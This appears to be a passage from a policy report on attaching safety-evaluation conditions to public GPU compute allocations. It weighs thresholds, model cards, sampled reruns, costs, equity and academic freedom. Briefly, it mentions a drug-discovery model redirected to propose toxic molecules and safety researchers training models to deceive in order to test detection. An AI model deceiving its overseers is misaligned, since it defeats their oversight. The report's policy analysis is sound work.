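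The Act also has an exemption for research. According to its explanatory text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, the Act excludes models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and should not otherwise affect research on a model before it reaches the market. A group loses this protection if it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this market rule applies to developers anywhere in the world, so a laboratory in Bristol could come under the Act.

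The pharmacy group would probably still have no duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, because it is adapting someone else's. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, people who modify a model normally take on those duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^23 operations, the group would have to use more than 2 × 10^23 to pass that threshold. That is about 139,000 GPU hours, and the group has 10,000.

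The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page acknowledges that these guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to use the enforcement powers it gained in August 2026. A funder can't use an official European testing standard either. The Commission has not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

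### Small projects with serious risks

A funder could set a lower threshold of its own. A threshold of 50,000 GPU hours would cover every project in the open access call and none on the Gateway route. A fusion group that spent a million hours modelling plasma would have to write a safety evaluation, although the public would not use its model for advice, while the pharmacists would be exempt, although a parent might use their model to decide how much paracetamol to give a child. The pharmacists would not be asked about responsible research when they applied, either. According to UKRI, reviewers on the Gateway route check whether the project fits the programme, whether access would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about compliance.

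Even small models in biology and chemistry can be dangerous. Heim and Anderljung describe scientists who had a drug-discovery AI system look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced several that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, tried to deal with this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the threshold for other models. Separate thresholds for each field are an improvement, but 10^23 operations still takes 69,000 GPU hours at the assumed rate. Sastry and colleagues accept that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. They note that cheap adjustments after training can change a model's abilities considerably, and that any given ability takes less computing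 to achieve as algorithms and chips improve. A threshold that covers the right projects in 2026 may therefore miss similar ones in 2028.

They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of governance altogether, largely to protect privacy. That makes sense for rules about computers people own or rent. But a funder that gives away computing time isn't intruding on anyone's private machine, so it can reasonably ask small projects a question or two.

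A funder could sort most applicants by asking whether their project will release a model that could injure somebody if it gave a wrong answer or was misused. The pharmacists would have to say yes, but the fusion group could truthfully say no. Heim and Anderljung suggest something similar, with stricter requirements for fields such as health care and biometric identification. They also warn that developers often can't predict how others will use a model, and some applicants would answer "no" too readily. Staff could check the answer against the project's abstract in a few minutes. Size would still be useful for general-purpose language models, whose uses are hardest to predict, and for deciding how closely to check each project.

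### Four versions of the condition

Once a funder knows which projects to cover, it could ask for a safety statement with the application, hold back the last GPU hours until the group submits a model card, require evaluations and rerun a random sample of them, or employ people to test models alongside the researchers. No funder seems to have tried the last three on AI models, so these predictions are based on experience elsewhere, and the percentages could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

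| Design | Compliance | Real change in the work | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement at application | Almost 100% | Small, unless an expert replies | Very little |
| Model card before the last hours | 80–90% | Small, though readers may learn more | Some, mostly of the format |
| Evaluation with sampled reruns | 75–90% | Moderate | Some, if groups publish tests that others can use |
| Service that tests with researchers | Over 90% | Largest | Most plausible, through the people it trains |

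Every applicant has to submit a required statement, so the funder can't learn anything from the compliance rate. Data management plans are the closest precedent. NSF approved the plans of 25 projects at Oregon State University, but 19 scored zero when researchers looked for their data. Stanford's ethics review does better because a panel reads each statement and may write back. But only four of 16 researchers could name something they had changed, and after six years Stanford has not named another institution that adopted the review. A statement is still worth having for risky projects, because it takes little effort and comes while researchers can still change their plans, for example while pharmacists can still add children's doses to their data.

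A model card would be due later, while the funder still had something to withhold. ACCESS, which allocates time on American supercomputers, holds back half of most awards until it receives a progress report. NIH reached 82% compliance with its open access rule after it began delaying grants, and 91% of the accepted papers in *PLOS ONE*'s checklist group came with a checklist. But the checklist hardly improved the papers, because nobody checked them against it. The experience at *Nature* suggests that authors would admit to more of what they had not done if a funder's staff read the cards.

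Under this design, a group that needs its last hours to finish training must write the card before the final model exists, so the card will describe an earlier version. The funder would have to ask for an update with the final report, when it has no hours left to withhold. Some groups might keep writing cards for models the funder did not support, because better cards on Hugging Face seem to attract more downloads. They would probably keep the sections on training but write little about limitations, as most developers there do.

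Sampled reruns are meant to raise *q*, the chance of catching an empty answer in the three-choice model. Suppose a funder tells 40 groups that it will rerun the evaluations of eight chosen at random, and its staff recognise 80% of the empty evaluations they examine. Then *q* is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. That is just above the 14.25% threshold at which the pharmacists, with no tools, would do better to test properly. If the staff recognise only half, *q* falls to 10% and the pharmacists have a reason to fake the evaluation. With a ready-made test the threshold is 4.25%, so either recognition rate would be enough.

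The 16% leaves funders little room for leniency. If officials halve the penalty because removing a whole allocation seems harsh, the threshold without tools doubles to 28.5%. The best evidence for this design comes from the two strict journals, where data sharing rose from under a quarter of articles to about 70% when the rules changed, though journals have a more immediate penalty than most funders.

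A rerun's results also needn't match exactly, because models don't always answer the same way twice. If the pharmacists reported 31 unsafe answers out of 300, chance alone could plausibly move the total by up to about 15. Getting 40 in a rerun would be no reason for suspicion, but getting 90 would. Someone who knows medicines also has to read the questions, because a rerun can't show whether they were the right ones to ask.

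The main evidence for a staffed service comes from the Parkinson's funder that checks every draft. The share of new datasets in an archive rose from 21% in first drafts to 88% in published versions, though there was no comparison group. Imperial College London's reporting of trial results also improved greatly after it started running workshops and sending reminders, but MPs were pressing all British universities to report at the time.

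For the pharmacists, an evaluation specialist might spend two weeks helping to write questions like the ones real parents ask, run them and interpret the results. A doctoral student who sat in on this work could test the next model without help, wherever it was trained. This is the most plausible way for safety practices to spread under any of the four designs, since 58% of the American life scientists in the genetics survey said their advisers' practices had encouraged them to share data. But nobody has followed students from such a service into their next jobs, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the design with the most promising effects. As a safeguard, someone other than the specialist who helped a group should decide whether it has met the condition.

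The service and the reruns would support each other. Specialists who had helped three medical groups could turn their questions into a shared test. That would reduce the work for the fourth group and make a small sample of reruns enough of a deterrent.

### What the checks would cost

A programme as large as the 2026 British call has 8 million GPU hours for 40 projects, an average of 200,000 each. Rerunning evaluations for eight projects at 500 GPU hours each would use 4,000 hours, or 0.05% of the total. Rerunning them for all 40 would use 0.25%.

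For a simple chatbot test, 500 hours is generous. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, with up to 10,000 prompts, probably needed less than $100 of computing. Tests of agents would need more computing, because each attempt at a long task can take hours.

Staff time would cost more than the computing. No funder seems to have published figures for this kind of check, so the times below are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own:

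| Task | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every report | 40 reports, 6 hours each | 240 |
| Setting up and rerunning evaluations | 8 projects, 40 hours each | 320 |
| Specialists judging the questions and marking | 8 projects, 10 hours each | 80 |
| Answering queries and settling disputes | 40 projects, 4 hours each | 160 |
| Total | | 800 |

The checks would take about 800 hours of staff time, roughly half of one full-time post. At £60 an hour including overheads, that would cost £48,000. If a GPU hour is worth £2, the reruns would cost £8,000 and the programme's total computing time would be worth £16 million. Staff and reruns together would cost £56,000, or 0.35% of the value of that computing time.

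Most of the work would fall to the researchers, whose time doesn't appear in the funder's budget. If each of the 40 groups spent 60 hours on its evaluation, that would total 2,400 hours, three times as much as the funder's staff would spend. Ready-made tests that cut this to 25 hours per group would save 1,400 hours. Even if writing those tests took up most of a full-time post, they would still save time overall in the first year.

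A service would cost several times as much as the reruns. If specialists spent 80 hours with each group, plus 1,600 hours a year writing and updating tests, the funder would need 4,800 hours, or three full-time posts, at a cost of £288,000, or 1.8% of the value of the computing time. Two posts would be enough if only half of the projects planned to release a model that needed testing.

Finding these people might be harder than paying them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had a staff of 36 just days before the EU gained powers to demand access to the leading companies' models. That unit's work is much harder than checking a pharmacy department's test, but a team of two or three covering medicine, fusion, materials and language models would still have to rely on outside specialists for most of the subject knowledge.

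### Poorer universities

Public computing schemes exist partly to help researchers who can't afford their own machines. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) wrote that unequal access limits both who can work in AI and which ideas they pursue. Requiring safety work in return for compute could undo some of the benefit, because some groups would find the requirement harder to meet. In the earlier example, a machine-learning group could finish an evaluation in 15 hours, while the pharmacists needed 60. A wealthy university can also lend its researchers a lawyer, a data specialist or someone who has done an evaluation before.

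There is little direct evidence on making compute conditional on safety work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes that give academics access to AI models or computing time. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven published no measure of whether recipients had used it. The study also followed one award at an American university, where policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after the researcher asked, the department had issued only a ticket number.

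That researcher was Lavinda, and one unanswered request can't show how common such delays are. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden steps that only a university could complete, but found three across all ten schemes. Still, the case shows how two researchers with the same award can end up with different access if only one of their universities has an office that makes decisions. A safety condition that needed the university's signature would add another step that only the university could complete.

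A funder can avoid that by dealing directly with the research group. It can also match the amount of safety work to the risk, and give groups a ready-made test or a specialist's time. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly recommends extra support alongside any conditions. This works only if the funder pays for the help. Without it, the condition would most burden the groups that public computing was meant to reach. The funder could detect this early by recording how long each group took to get started and which groups gave up.

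### Moves to other computers

Researchers who dislike a condition can train their models elsewhere, but few would pay to do so. At £2 an hour, replacing 10,000 GPU hours would cost the pharmacists £20,000, while a 60-hour evaluation would cost them £3,600 in staff time. An average project in the illustrative programme would need £400,000 to replace its GPU hours. Heim and Anderljung also mention that university purchasing rules can make it hard for academics to buy computing time.

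The realistic alternative to the funder's compute is a machine the group can use for free, such as a departmental cluster. Many groups have access to one, since national facilities supply less than a third of the computing that British academics use. The groups that leave would tend to be those with small models, including some of the riskiest, and the funder would then know less about them.

A funder that also pays researchers' salaries can do better by attaching the condition to the grant, so that it covers the model wherever the group trains it. UKRI gives both grants and computing time, so it could do this in Britain for the projects it funds. The condition would not apply to a group that receives neither from UKRI.

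### Academic freedom

Some academics would object to officials deciding what is safe enough to publish. A government could use the same power to obstruct research it disliked in the name of safety. This worry is plausible because the White House has proposed letting political appointees check American grant proposals against the president's priorities.

The objection is strongest against a condition that lets a funder forbid release. It is weaker against one that requires a group to test its model and publish the results, but then lets the group decide whether to release it. EU law similarly doesn't regulate research until a model reaches the market. A group that only has to test and publish could report 31 dangerous answers and release the model anyway. That is probably acceptable for most models, since a hospital can read the report. It isn't acceptable for a tool that designs toxic molecules,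 so a funder may want the power to forbid release in that case, with an appeal to scientists outside the government.

The wording also has to protect safety researchers who study dangerous behaviour. They sometimes train a model to deceive in order to test ways of detecting deception, and such a model should do badly on a safety evaluation.

Checking compliance could be intrusive too. Sastry and colleagues warn that the jobs people run on a supercomputer may contain private or sensitive information, and that careless monitoring could be disastrous for privacy. A funder checking evaluations needs the test questions, the answers and a copy of the model, but doesn't need to watch the group's other jobs.

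### Delay

Small allocations are short, so even a brief safety review could be long by comparison. UKRI aims to give Gateway users access within two months of applying, and they then have three months to use their hours. A four-week review before access would extend that two-month target by about half. The larger call allowed even less time. The *AI open access call* set an application deadline of 17 July 2026 and let the first projects start on 24 August, which left 38 days to check, review and rank every proposal.

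Delays from paperwork are real. Even *PLOS ONE*'s unchecked checklist added a median of four days, and Stanford's panel takes one or two weeks.

Most of this delay is avoidable, because a funder doesn't need to finish a safety review before a project starts. The pharmacists can train their model while a specialist reads their test plan. A funder that holds back the last compute hours until it has seen some results could promise an answer within ten working days and release the hours automatically if it misses the deadline. Some weak evaluations would get through in busy months. A few projects, such as those building tools to design toxins or viruses, should wait for approval, and a month's delay seems reasonable for them.

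### Work finished after the allocation ends

Withholding compute hours works only while the group still wants them. The pharmacists' allocation lasts three months, but they might fine-tune the model again on their own computer and release it a year later. By then the version they tested would be out of date. The funder could write its terms to cover any model trained partly with its hours, but it may never learn that a new version exists.

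The Alaskan oil spill council had this problem when its staff asked for data from old projects, some of which had finished two decades earlier. They recovered any data from only 26% of the projects.

A funder's best remaining penalty is to withhold the next allocation. Empire AI already requires a report on the last allocation before granting another. UKRI could likewise ask returning applicants to list every model they have released from earlier work, with a link to the evaluation of the released version. Staff could check the list against Hugging Face in a few minutes.

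Some groups will have no GPU hours left to test a late version, so the funder could set aside 500 for each project to use in the year after it ends. For 40 projects, that is 20,000 GPU hours, or 0.25% of the programme's total. This would help groups that want to test, but a group that never plans to apply again could still ignore the condition. Short of taking legal action over the terms, the funder could do little more than record publicly that the evaluation was missing.
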